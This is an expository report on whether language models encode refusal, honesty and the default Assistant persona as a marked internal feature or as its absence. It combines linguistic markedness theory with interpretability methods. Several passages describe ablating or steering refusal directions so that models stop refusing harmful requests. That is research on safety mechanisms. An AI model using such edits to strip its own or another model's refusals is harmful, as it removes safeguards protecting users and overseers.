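# Are safe and default behaviours in language models encoded as the absence of a marked feature?

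## What is markedness, and what would it mean inside a language model?

Markedness is a term from linguistics for a lopsided contrast between two forms, such as *lion* and *lioness*. *Lioness* has the ending *-ess* and refers only to females. *Lion* has no ending for "male" and can refer to a male or to any member of the species. A reader can tell it apart from *lioness* only by the missing *-ess*. Linguists call *lioness* the marked form and *lion* the unmarked one.

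A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to answer most requests and to refuse harmful ones. Inside the network, refusing may be marked relative to answering, as *lioness* is relative to *lion*. The network would add a distinct internal signal, comparable to *-ess*, when a request calls for refusal, and would answer whenever that signal is missing. But answering could also have its own signal. The same question applies to honesty and deception, and to the helpful Assistant character that a chat model plays unless a user asks it to play someone else.

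The answer matters in practice because researchers try to make models safer partly by strengthening, removing or monitoring internal signals. If a behaviour is the absence of a signal, there is nothing to strengthen or monitor. No published study seems to have tested this idea under the name of markedness, so the evidence comes from experiments run for other purposes. The linguists' distinctions help in interpreting those experiments, because linguists learned early that an observer can easily mistake the unmarked side for the marked one.

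### One-sided, graded and two-sided contrasts

Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a Russian linguist of the Prague School, introduced the concept of markedness in the 1930s in his work on speech sounds. *Contributions of N. S. Trubetzkoy to Phonological Theory* (Dresher, 2019) describes the classes into which he sorted contrasts. In a one-sided (*privative*) contrast, one member has a mark and the other lacks it. For example, speakers make both German *b* and *p* by closing the lips, but only *b* has voicing, a vibration of the vocal cords. In a graded contrast, the members have different degrees of a single property, such as vowel height. In a two-sided (*equipollent*) contrast, each member has a property of its own. For example, speakers make *p* with the lips and *t* with the tongue, so *t* is not a *p* with something left out. Trubetzkoy held that most contrasts are two-sided. A claim that a language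 model encodes two opposite behaviours as a one-sided contrast therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that both behaviours exist.

Trubetzkoy compared two sounds by setting aside what they share. *P* and *b* both use the lips and a full closure, and the mark is what remains after these are removed. Refusing and answering are likewise both replies in the user's language, on the user's topic, and usually polite. The proposal that answering has no feature of its own concerns only what differs between them, so answering a question about bread would still use internal features for bread.

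The sounds alone don't determine which member of a pair is marked. *P* and *b* differ in both muscular tension and voicing. In German, only voicing matters to the contrast, so *b* is marked, as voiced. In other languages only tension matters, so *p* is marked, as tense. In a language that uses both properties, the contrast is two-sided. Dresher gives similar examples with vowels. German, Polabian (an extinct Slavic language) and Finnish all have *i*, *ü* and *u*, but Trubetzkoy analysed the contrasts among them differently in each language, based on how the vowels behave in the system. Someone who has only a model's refusals and answers cannot tell which of the two is marked, just as someone who has only a recording of a *p* and a *b* cannot.

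Trubetzkoy's main evidence was neutralisation, the suspension of a contrast in certain positions. German speakers distinguish *t* from *d* in *buntes* ("colourful") and *Bundes* ("of the federation"), but only *t* can occur at the end of a syllable, so they pronounce *bunt* and *Bund* alike. The member that appears where the contrast is suspended is the unmarked one, so *t* is unmarked and *d* is marked. A rough counterpart for a language model is text that gives it nothing to refuse or answer, such as a weather report with no request in it. If refusal is the marked side of a one-sided contrast, the network's internal state on the weather report should match, with respect to this contrast, its state when it answers a request.

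The test can fail. Bybee (2010), in *Markedness*, gives a counterexample from languages with a subjunctive, where some subordinate clauses suspend the contrast between moods and the form that appears is the marked subjunctive. Some linguists answered that a marked context attracts a marked form, but Bybee thinks this repair weakens the theory further. Similarly, a prompt that a researcher designed to be neutral could be odd enough to activate the signal in a model that it was meant to leave inactive.

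### "Not harmful", or nothing about harm

Roman Jakobson, Trubetzkoy's colleague, extended the idea from sounds to meanings and noticed an ambiguity. His example was Russian *oslica*, a female donkey, beside *osël*, a donkey. Haspelmath (2006) explains in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* that the unmarked word has no specification for sex, so the contrast is between A and "indifference between A and non-A". Yet in the right context *osël* can mean specifically a male. Bybee shows the same double use in the English singular. In "The cow is a domestic animal" the singular has nothing to do with number, while in "the cow is in the garden" it means one cow. Linda Waugh, in *Marked and unmarked* (1982), discusses a zero-interpretation, in which the property is irrelevant or left open, and a minus-interpretation, in which the lack of the mark signals the opposite.

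Calling a model's behaviour "safe" hides this ambiguity. Suppose that a network has an internal signal for harmful requests, and that the signal is inactive when a user asks for a bread recipe. Under the zero-interpretation, the network represents nothing about harm, and the signal would be inactive in the same way for a weather report or a page of random letters. Under the minus-interpretation, the network represents the request as harmless. An inactive harm signal is compatible with both, so to support the minus-interpretation a researcher would have to find something else in the network that is present for harmless requests and absent for text to which the question of harm does not apply.

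Networks are able to represent an absence in this positive way. *What is Missing?* (2026) gives a constructive proof for deep neural networks in general. The recipe has two ingredients: a negative connection from the units that detect a concept, and a source of positive input that switches the receiving unit on when those detectors are quiet. In the simplest version the receiving unit computes

z = max(0, b − w·c)

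where c is the strength of the concept's signal, w is a positive weight and b is a positive constant. With b = 1 and w = 2, the unit's value is 1 when the concept is absent and falls to 0 once c reaches 0.5. Without the constant b the unit would stay at 0 whatever happened. A network that encodes "not harmful" therefore has to pay for it with an input that pushes the other way.

How to interpret the unit depends on the source of its positive input. If the input is constant, the unit is on for every text in which no harm is detected, including weather reports, so it acts as a default. If the input is a signal that someone is making a request, the unit is on only for requests in which no harm is detected, which is much closer to a judgement that the request is safe. Even then, the unit would be on for a harmful request that the detector missed, because its only information about harm comes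 from the detector. The proof shows that such units are possible, but it is not evidence that any language model has one for harm.

### Which sense of "marked"

Haspelmath argues for giving up the word "marked" altogether. He counts twelve senses of it in the linguistic literature, related only by family resemblance. One linguist calls the English past tense marked because it has the ending *-ed*, and another calls a construction marked because it is rare in texts. Syntacticians in Noam Chomsky's tradition call a setting of the grammar marked if a child adopts it only when the evidence forces the choice, and the unmarked setting is the default. Other linguists mean that a form is hard to pronounce, hard to process, or uncommon among the world's languages. Haspelmath writes that many linguists seem unaware of the senses they don't use. He would have them say "rare" when they mean rare and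 "overtly coded" when they mean that a form has an ending. He also argues that frequency of use explains most of the asymmetries between marked and unmarked forms.

Bybee thinks the phenomena behind the word "markedness" are real and deserve an explanation, but she agrees that the word now often means little more than "unusual". Comrie's definition for contemporary linguistics, in *Markedness*, supports this last point, since it defines the unmarked value as the more usual, expected or natural one.

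Haspelmath's objection applies to language models. In ordinary use, a chat assistant answers far more often than it refuses, so answering is "unmarked" in the frequency sense. On a test set of harmful requests, refusing is more common, so refusing is the unmarked behaviour. Neither frequency is evidence of how the network encodes answering or refusing.

This report uses "marked" in only one sense, overtly coded, as *-ed* marks the past tense. Inside a model, a side of a contrast is marked if the network has an internal property that distinguishes that side. Frequency is a separate fact. It may well cause the coding, as Haspelmath believes it does in languages, but that is a claim about how training works and needs its own evidence. Even in languages, frequency and coding don't always match. In the texts that the linguist Joseph Greenberg counted, singular nouns outnumbered plurals by about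 three to one, and the plural is the form that typically gets the ending. But Welsh has *plu* for "feathers" and the longer *pluen* for a single feather.

"Default" here means the side of a contrast that appears when nothing calls for the other. Haspelmath lists this as one sense of "unmarked", the elsewhere case. His example is Mam, a Mayan language. Its speakers use the antipassive construction when they leave the object unmentioned, when they put the agent in focus and in a few other situations, and they use the ergative construction everywhere else. The ergative is therefore the default in Mam, but that doesn't mean it lacks endings. Whether a model's default behaviours are also uncoded is an open question, so the definition of "default" should not assume that they are.

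### Activations, directions and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long, called the token's activation. One can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property that the model represents internally, and researchers usually identify it with a direction, which is a line through this space along which the property varies. The further an activation lies along the "French" direction, for example, the more strongly the model represents the text as French.

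Linguists use "feature" differently. Michael Shapiro, in *The Sense of Grammar*, reports Jakobson's distinction between a distinctive feature and a mark. For long and short vowels, the distinctive feature is quantity, the dimension on which they differ, and the mark is length, which only the long vowel has. A direction in a model is at first only a dimension, like quantity, and showing that one end of it is a mark takes further work.

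A common way to find a direction is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a property from activations. Neither method shows which side of the contrast is marked, because subtracting the averages in the opposite order gives the same line pointing the other way, and a probe that detects refusal detects answering equally well if you swap the labels.

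Interventions give more. Write h for an activation and v for a direction of length 1. The product v·h is then the amount of the property that h contains. Steering adds some quantity α of the direction while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the activation towards one end of the line and a negative α towards the other. Ablation removes the direction by projecting it out:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

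Ablation makes v·h′ exactly zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, in two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Researchers sometimes set the component to a reference value, such as its average over ordinary text, instead of zero. This choice matters a lot because a component of zero does not necessarily mean that the property is absent.

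Directions found by comparing two sets of examples depend on the researcher's choice of sets. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding features without such a choice. An autoencoder is a small network that turns its input into an intermediate code and then rebuilds the input from it. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, contrasts the older use of autoencoders for compression, where the code is much shorter than the input, with the sparse kind, which relies on a code whose entries are mostly zero. In interpretability work the code is usually longer than the input, and its units, called latents, form a large dictionary. A standard version computes

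z = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz + d

where x is the activation, z the list of latent values and x̂ the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the latents. Under that penalty most latents are zero on any given token, and those that remain often correspond to recognisable concepts.

The max(0, …) in the SAE formula makes each latent either active or silent, just as an ending is there or not. This makes SAEs seem well suited to the question, but it also means they impose this format on everything. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that many concepts run along an axis with two meaningful ends, such as positive and negative sentiment. A single latent could represent the whole axis if it could take negative values. When it can't, the SAE either splits the axis into two latents or loses one end. The paper proposes keeping the latents with the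 largest absolute values, whatever their sign. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does something similar with separate learned thresholds for positive and negative values, and notes that splitting uses two dictionary entries per axis.

If an SAE has a latent for refusal and none for answering, the model's encoding may be one-sided, or the SAE may have missed one end of a two-ended axis. Finding a latent for each would also be ambiguous, because the two latents could be halves of a single axis. An SAE can also represent a property without a latent. A property present in nearly all of the SAE's training data adds nearly the same amount to every activation, and the constant d can reproduce that amount without incurring the penalty. Default behaviours are the most likely to be missed this way. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence for a missing feature unless steering or ablation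 supports it.

### Three hypotheses

A language model always produces some next token, even when every signal for refusal, deception or role-play is inactive. Its default is what it does in that case. The hypotheses below differ on what, if anything, inside the network produces that default. The example is refusing versus answering, with refusing provisionally treated as marked.

With an *absent default*, answering has no feature of its own. The network computes a refusal signal and refuses when the signal is strong enough. Otherwise, the rest of its processing produces an answer. This is the *lion* and *lioness* pattern. The refusal signal may vary in strength, which makes the contrast graded as well, but the bottom of the scale must be a true zero.

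In an *active default*, answering has features of its own, which are on unless something inhibits them. The unit z = max(0, b − w·c) is a small example, where c is the refusal signal and z is the feature that drives answering. Similarly, Bybee argues that the progressive in grammar ("she is running") has a rather specific meaning, that of an agent actively engaged in something. She is objecting to an analysis of verbal aspect that defines the progressive as neither perfective nor habitual, which makes it look like a mere default. A default may therefore have content of its own even when it can be defined by what it lacks.

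In a two-sided contrast, answering and refusing each have their own features, which activate only when something in the text triggers them. Neither behaviour is just the absence of the other's features, in the same way that *t* is not *p* with a feature removed.

| | Absent default | Active default | Two-sided contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features specific to answering | None | Present, and on in most text | Present, and on only when a request calls for an answer |
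| Ablating the refusal feature on a request that the model would refuse | The model answers | The model answers | The model neither refuses nor properly answers |
| Ablating the answering features on a harmless request | There is nothing to ablate | Answering breaks down | Answering breaks down |
| Text in which the contrast is idle | Resembles answering | Resembles answering | Resembles neither |

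Removing the refusal feature cannot show whether the default is absent or active, because the model should then answer in either case. That result is evidence only against a two-sided contrast, and weak evidence even then, because a harmful request is still a request and may activate features for both answering and refusing. To distinguish an absent default from an active one, researchers can look for features specific to the default and remove them on inputs where nothing calls for the marked side. If the default breaks down while the model's general competence survives, the default was active. If nobody can find such features, that supports an absent default, but only as far as the search was thorough. Researchers can also add the refusal direction to a harmless request, which should weaken the features for answering before the model refuses if the default is active, whereas an absent default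 has no such features to weaken.

A single model could fit different hypotheses for different contrasts, and two models could fit different hypotheses for the same contrast. Trubetzkoy judged contrasts language by language. Jakobson later held that all contrasts are one-sided and that the marked side is the same in every language, and Bybee's counterexamples are evidence against that stronger theory. She also objects to forcing two-way features onto categories with more than two members, since second person, for example, is not the absence of first and third. Refusing and answering are close to being a pair, but the Assistant contrasts with every other character a model can play, and some of what distinguishes it from a pirate may not distinguish it from a librarian.

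## Why might training leave the common behaviour unmarked?

Haspelmath argues that frequency explains most marking in human languages, and a similar argument can be made for neural networks. If training penalises activity inside the network, a signal for the rare behaviour incurs a smaller total penalty than a signal for the common one, because it is on less often.

Suppose that 2% of the requests a model receives call for refusal. The network could have a signal that is on for those 2%, or one that is on for the other 98%. Either signal would show which kind of request has arrived, but the second would be active 49 times as often.

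An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. If 2% of requests call for refusal, each of those carries −log₂ 0.02 ≈ 5.6 bits, and each ordinary request carries about 0.03. Although marking the rare side makes the signal active on the more informative requests, the average is 0.02 × 5.6 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.14 bits per request whichever side is marked, so rarity alone gives no reason to mark the rare side. The argument also has to assume that training pushes networks towards sparse codes, in which most signals are off most of the time. That would favour marking the rare side because the signal would be active less often.

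### Does a network pay for activity?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the common behaviour unmarked because its training penalises the sum of its latents. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out what this penalty implies for data that vary along a single line. When the penalty is small, the best reference point is the median of the data. If more than half of the data sit at one end of the line, the best SAE uses one latent. Otherwise it uses two latents that point in opposite directions.

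An SAE can therefore mark the wrong behaviour, as well as miss a feature entirely. Suppose a network marks answering by adding 1 along some direction on the 98% of requests it answers, and adds nothing on the 2% it refuses. The median value along that direction is then 1. An ideal SAE takes 1 as its reference point and needs only one latent, which subtracts 1 on the refused requests. A researcher would find a latent for refusal and none for answering, although the network had marked answering and left refusal unmarked.

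The language model's own basic training objective has no such penalty and rewards only accurate prediction of the next token. Crowding might create an indirect pressure. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and each active feature interferes with reading the others. A feature that is on for 2% of inputs rarely interferes. One that is on for 98% interferes almost constantly, but the network can correct for a constant disturbance by adjusting its biases, the fixed numbers it adds at each layer. If p is the fraction of inputs for which a feature is on, the remaining variation is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 in both cases. Crowding is therefore a reason to avoid features that are on half of the time, but a much weaker reason to prefer marking 2% of inputs over marking 98%.

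Models also have some features that are active very often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. To check whether SAE training had produced these latents by accident, they removed the directions the latents covered from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned far fewer frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no comparable effect. Some of the frequent latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others help regulate the model's confidence in its predictions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model always represents position because it is always relevant to the next token. Being a helpful assistant is relevant to every token of a chat reply,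 so a model could have a permanently active feature for that too.

A property can also be too rare in the training data for a model to represent it clearly. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum with a lot of abusive content. They trained probes to detect toxic text from the model's activations. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average when 4chan supplied 25% of the training data than when it supplied none, and very accurate probes could be trained on more parts of the network. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, the direction for an under-represented feature overlapped less with the others as that feature's share of the data grew. Under the economy argument, the rare side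 of a contrast should have the signal, but a network that has seen very few examples of that side may not have a distinct signal for it.

### Artificial languages that mark the rare or the common case

*Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking* (Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) tests whether language models learn a grammatical rule more easily when it marks the rare case. It studies rules that mark a subject or object only when it has a certain property. Modern Hebrew, for example, puts *et* before a definite object ("the student") and nothing before an indefinite one ("a student"). Objects are more often indefinite, so Hebrew marks the less common kind, as do most languages with rules of this type.

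The researchers made 18 versions of a corpus of English film and television subtitles, about 184 million tokens long, inserting marker tokens into each version according to a different rule system. They then trained a separate GPT-2-small, a small, early language model, from scratch on each version. Half of the systems were "natural", with markers on the less usual cases, and half were "inverse". For example, a natural rule that marks animate objects applied to 11% of the simple clauses in the corpus, and its inverse, which marks inanimate objects, applied to 89%.

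For each system, the test used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a marker was present. A model passed an item if it gave the correct sentence the higher average probability per token, so guessing would score 50%. Models averaged about 85% for natural rules and 68% for inverse ones on the 12 systems in which the marker depended on a single subject or object. The six systems that required comparing the subject with the object were hard in general, with an average of 59%. Models trained on inverse rules were worse at learning when to use the marker, but in all 18 systems they learned where in the sentence it belonged, and probes could still read properties such as animacy from their activations.

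Marker frequency explains only part of this. Across the 18 systems, accuracy was lower where markers were more common (a correlation of −0.56), but the correlation almost disappeared within the six natural single-argument systems. Natural rules produce fewer markers by definition, so the design could not separate the effect of naturalness from that of marker frequency. Deng and colleagues' proposed explanation is that models trained on next-token prediction learn best from nearby cues that reduce uncertainty, and a natural system puts an explicit cue next to the less predictable arguments. But the markers came after the words they marked, so a model that reads from left to right could use them to predict only what followed, not the surprising word itself.

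English may also have helped, since it already marks plurals and leaves singulars unmarked, and the study used one small architecture and one random seed. More importantly, the markers were tokens in the text. The study is evidence that prediction training favours learning a code that marks the rare case, but it doesn't show that a network builds its own internal signals the same way. The probe results give reason for caution about this, because the models represented animacy whether or not the rule marked the rare value.

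### Norms that texts leave unstated

Ordinary English also leaves common cases unmarked. Writers in the United States often specify "female CEO" or "Black president" but write just "CEO" or "president" when the person is male or white. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, argue that this habit distorts a standard test for bias. The test inserts different group names into the same sentence and checks whether the model's judgement changes. One test sentence defines a cartoonist as a person who draws cartoons, with a racial adjective added before "cartoonist".

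The team trained models from several families, including Llama and Mistral, to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. For each racial group, they computed how often a model wrongly called a positive or neutral sentence negative, and subtracted the average across groups. On one set of sentences, most models made this error significantly more often than average when the text said "white". All of them were also less likely than average to mistake such sentences for positive ones. The models appeared to be biased against white people in a pattern similar to the one for African Americans. Models that were only prompted to classify the sentences showed much the same pattern, so the classification training was probably not the cause.

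Kohankhaki and colleagues think the result is an artefact. Texts usually leave whiteness unstated, so a sentence that states it is unusual, and the model may be reacting to that. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it directly, for example by varying how often the training data mention whiteness. If they are right, stating a default makes it marked. The same could happen when a researcher instructs a chat assistant to behave like an assistant in order to find its default.

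### From pretraining to chat

The economy argument also depends on which texts a behaviour is common in, because a chat model learns from several collections in turn. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens that emphasise mathematics, code and question answering, and already include some examples of following instructions. The model then trains on long documents before post-training makes it an assistant. Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example replies. The model then learns from pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) and finally from rewards.

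Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, followed the representation of harm through 39 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. For each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violation, they computed a difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts. These directions separated the two sets almost perfectly even in the untrained network, because the sets used different words. On pairs of prompts with matching structure, separation was near chance in the untrained network and improved during training.

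The seven directions overlapped but never merged into one, and privacy stayed furthest from the rest. The method itself produces some overlap because every direction starts from the average of harmless prompts. If that average and the averages for two kinds of harm were all equally far apart, the two resulting directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means identical. Still, the differences among the seven suggest that a model has several marks for harm, and "harmless" might simply be the absence of all of them. Directions from about 80,000 steps into pretraining also worked on later versions, including the finished chat model, so the model could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones long before it was trained as an assistant. The largest single change in the directions came between the base model and the SFT version, although the number of training steps between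 the two is unknown.

The researchers then steered the finished chat model with directions from different stages of training. Directions from the start of pretraining did not control refusal reliably. Those from 100,000 steps onward changed the refusal rate modestly, and those from post-training had much stronger effects. Without steering, the model refused 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Steering towards harm sometimes made it refuse nearly all of them, but steering the other way lowered refusals only a little. If a harm signal were the only cause of refusal, subtracting enough of it should have left almost no refusals. Pace and colleagues conclude that harmfulness is one input to refusal among others, but subtraction may also not have brought the signal to its true "none" level.

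Post-training thus seems to connect an existing representation of harm to a new behaviour. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) reports a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B between what post-training keeps and what it changes. The direction that separates true from false statements was nearly the same in the base model and the version after SFT, but the refusal direction was very different. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests and the SFT version refused 99%, while both refused about 1% of harmless ones.

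Counting examples mostly points to refusal as the rarer behaviour. In the SFT data for OLMo 3's chat version, about 110,000 of 2.15 million prompts (5%) concern safety, so refusals are rare there, as they presumably are in pretraining. (SAEs trained only on pretraining text have few latents for refusal.) But developers choose these proportions. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which moves safety training to an earlier stage, follows it with one of three SFT sets, in which half (the default), all or none of the prompts call for refusal. When refusing and complying are equally common, each carries one bit of information, and the economy argument doesn't favour leaving either one unmarked. How often the model itself refuses can also change during post-training. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* reports that safety-related values in an OLMo 3 chat model rose during SFT and then fell during DPO,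 mostly because the model became less inclined to refuse.

The economy argument predicts a feature for assistant behaviour after pretraining but not after chat training. Suppose one pretraining document in 1,000 is a helpful reply to a request. Knowing that a document is one of these provides about 10 bits of information, so the model should have a feature that marks it. In chat training, every example is a helpful reply or a polite refusal, so knowing that an assistant is speaking provides almost no information, and the most economical code would have no feature for it. Post-training could change the weights so that the model produces assistant-like text without any special signal, in which case the default would be encoded as the absence of a feature. It could instead keep the feature from pretraining and switch it on whenever the text has the format of a chat, in which case the default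 would be encoded as an active feature. The second change may well be easier to learn, because the feature already exists and post-training is short compared with pretraining. The feature could then stay on in every chat indefinitely, because the prediction objective does not penalise activity.

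## How can one tell which side of a contrast is marked?

The difference in means between two opposite behaviours is not enough to tell which one is marked. For example, the difference between refusing and answering can't be identified as a refusal feature from the vector alone, because a property that only refusals have and an opposite property that only answers have would produce the same vector.

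Let s be everything that A and B have in common, and v what distinguishes them. If A is marked, the two averages are s + v and s. If B is marked by the opposite property, they are s and s − v. If each side has half of the difference, they are s + v/2 and s − v/2. Subtracting B's average from A's gives v in all three cases, so we can't tell from the result which side is marked. We would need to know s, which the subtraction removes.

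### Finding a neutral point

Suppose behaviour A averages 5 along some direction and behaviour B averages 2. To tell which side is marked, we need a third measurement, on inputs that call for neither behaviour.

| Average on neutral inputs | A minus neutral | B minus neutral | Apparent encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.2 | A is marked |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 | B is marked |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Neither side is the default |
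| 0 | 5 | 2 | Both sides have the property, A more strongly |

The last row looks like Trubetzkoy's graded contrast, but the choice of neutral inputs could also produce it. Refusals and answers both follow requests, so if the neutral inputs are weather reports, a signal for "someone is asking for something" could move A and B away from the neutral average together. Ideally the neutral inputs would match the other two groups in everything except the contrast, but this is often impossible. Small gaps can also be noise. If individual inputs vary with a standard deviation of 2, an average over 100 of them has a standard error of 0.2, so a neutral average of 2.2 is indistinguishable from B's.

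Ablating the direction sets the value to 0, which lies outside both groups, on the far side of B. If the model's behaviour then changes, the cause might be the loss of A's property or the push beyond B. When the neutral average is 4.8 and B is marked, ablation gives the activation more of B's mark than a typical B example has, instead of removing the mark.

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) calls the two kinds of comparison bipolar and unipolar. A bipolar difference subtracts the average for one pole from the average for its opposite, such as negative from positive sentiment. A unipolar difference subtracts an "absence reference" from the average for one pole. The reference is the average of examples the researcher picked, so "absence" means whatever those examples have in common.

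A researcher who has neutral examples can compute a unipolar difference for each side. If one difference is close to zero, that side is the default. If the two differences have similar lengths and point in opposite directions, A and B are two ends of one axis. If they are at right angles, each side has a property of its own, as in a two-sided contrast. The bipolar direction alone cannot distinguish the last two cases. Take two dimensions, with A at (3, 0), B at (0, 3) and neutral inputs at (0, 0). The neutral point projects onto the midpoint between A and B, as it would if they were opposites, even though it is about 2.1 units away from the line that joins them.

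Some methods set the neutral point without measuring it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative examples along a line whose origin is their overall mean. That is a reasonable way to see how far the groups overlap, but it can't show which side is marked, because the origin depends on how many examples of each there are. Suppose A averages 5 and B averages 2. With equal numbers of each, the origin is 3.5, so A is at 1.5 and B at −1.5, and any contrast would look symmetrical. With nine examples of B for each example of A, the origin moves to 2.3 and A looks marked. The paper also reports a case in which the two groups overlap considerably along this line although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. In that case, the neutral average on the line would be little evidence of marking, because the behaviours differ partly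 in other directions.

### Why zero does not mean "none"

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, worked out what an edit has to do if zero is not a meaningful reference point. Their derivation starts from the usual picture. Let h be an activation and r a direction, which need not have length 1. One can split h into a part at right angles to r and a multiple of r:

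h = h⊥ + αr, where α = (r·h)/‖r‖²

If r stands for refusal, α is the amount of refusal in the activation. Steering adds to α and ablation sets it to 0. Both treat α = 0 as "no refusal", which is correct only if the zero vector represents the absence of refusal. Marshall and colleagues doubt that it does, because most behaviours are usually present to some degree and typical activations are often far from the origin.

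The position of the origin is also partly arbitrary. In a simple network, one could add the same constant to every activation at one layer and adjust the next layer's biases to cancel it. The outputs would stay the same, but the point that used to be at zero would have moved. Language models are less flexible because they rescale activations according to their distance from the origin, but that rescaling doesn't make zero the value for "no refusal".

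The remedy is to choose a reference point h₀ and split only the displacement from it:

h = h₀ + (h − h₀)⊥ + αr, where α = r·(h − h₀)/‖r‖²

Multiplying out gives α = (r·h)/‖r‖² − (r·h₀)/‖r‖². The last term is a constant, the same for every input. A linear function plus a constant is called affine, hence the paper's title. The amount α is now 0 at h₀ instead of at the origin. To set it to a chosen value a, one removes the activation's component along r, puts back the component that the reference point has, and adds a copies of r:

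h′ = h − [(r·h)/‖r‖²] r + [(r·h₀)/‖r‖²] r + a r

Two requirements determine h₀ and r. With a = 0, edited activations should have the same average along r as examples without the behaviour, so h₀ can be the average of those examples. With a = 1, they should have the same average along r as examples with the behaviour. The step from a = 0 to a = 1 must then equal the gap between the two averages, so r has to be the full difference in means, without rescaling. Marshall and colleagues call the result affine concept editing (ACE).

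In the example with A at 5 and B at 2, r has length 3 and α = (x − 2)/3. The edits have these effects on a typical member of each group:

| Edit | A, originally 5 | B, originally 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add r | 8 | 5 |
| Ablate to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate to zero, then add r | 3 | 3 |
| ACE with a = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ACE with a = 1 | 5 | 5 |

Adding r turns a typical B into a typical A, but it pushes an A far beyond its group. Ablating r before adding it gives the same result for every input, but that result depends on where the origin is. Only ACE reliably puts an input in one group or the other.

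Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on refusal in ten models, including Llama 3 70B. They edited every token's activation at one layer near the middle of the network, and another model judged whether each reply was a refusal. In Llama 3 8B, adding r left the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts far apart, so the same setting could make the model refuse one and answer the other. With ACE the rates were much closer, and they were closest at about a = −0.5 and a = 1.5. This means that moving an activation to the average for harmless prompts was not quite enough to make the model treat the prompt as harmless. The direction may have been slightly wrong, or some information about refusal may have survived elsewhere in the activation. A more thorough method of erasing that information did not help in preliminary tests.

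The clearest difference between zeroing and ACE appeared in Hermes Eagle, a model from the RWKV v5 family. RWKV models are recurrent, which means they process text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary, whereas most language models can look back at each earlier token. When the researchers set the refusal component to zero, Hermes Eagle produced strings of digits and fragments of words. With ACE at a = 0, it wrote coherent text for the same prompt. After inspecting the activations, the researchers concluded that zeroing was far too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2. For example, if A averaged 50 and B averaged 47, setting the value to 0 would move a typical activation by about 16 times the gap between the groups, producing activations that the later layers never receive in normal use.

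Ablation to zero therefore works in some models because zero happens to lie close enough to one of the groups, so its success is not evidence that this group lacks a feature.

ACE doesn't determine which side is marked either. Marshall and colleagues treat refusal as the behaviour and non-refusal as its absence, but they note that the labels could be swapped. Swapping them changes the sign of r, makes the average for refusals the reference point, and turns a into 1 − a, but every edit stays the same. ACE does provide a scale on which B is at 0 and A is at 1 for any model. The neutral inputs at 2.2, 3.5 and 4.8 in the example would be at about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93 on this scale.

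### Negative values that carry information

Zero can also be a misleading reference point for single neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and passes it through a fixed function. In older networks this function was usually ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0, so a neuron with a negative pre-activation was off. Most current language models use smoother functions. One of them, SiLU, turns −1 into about −0.27 and −3 into about −0.14, so later layers can distinguish one negative pre-activation from another.

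Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether models use negative pre-activations. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they picked the 1% of neurons whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve. They set these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero but kept the positive ones. The models became much worse at telling a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one, although the edit should have had little effect if a negative value meant that the neuron was off. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons did far less damage.

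The researchers also needed to rule out that the edit had just made the models worse in general. They zeroed the negative values of the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, adding more neurons until the models predicted ordinary text as badly as after the original edit. This took 20% to 50% of the neurons in each layer, depending on the model, and left grammar largely intact. On eight tests of reasoning, comprehension and similar skills, this second edit raised Llama's error rate by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the original edit.

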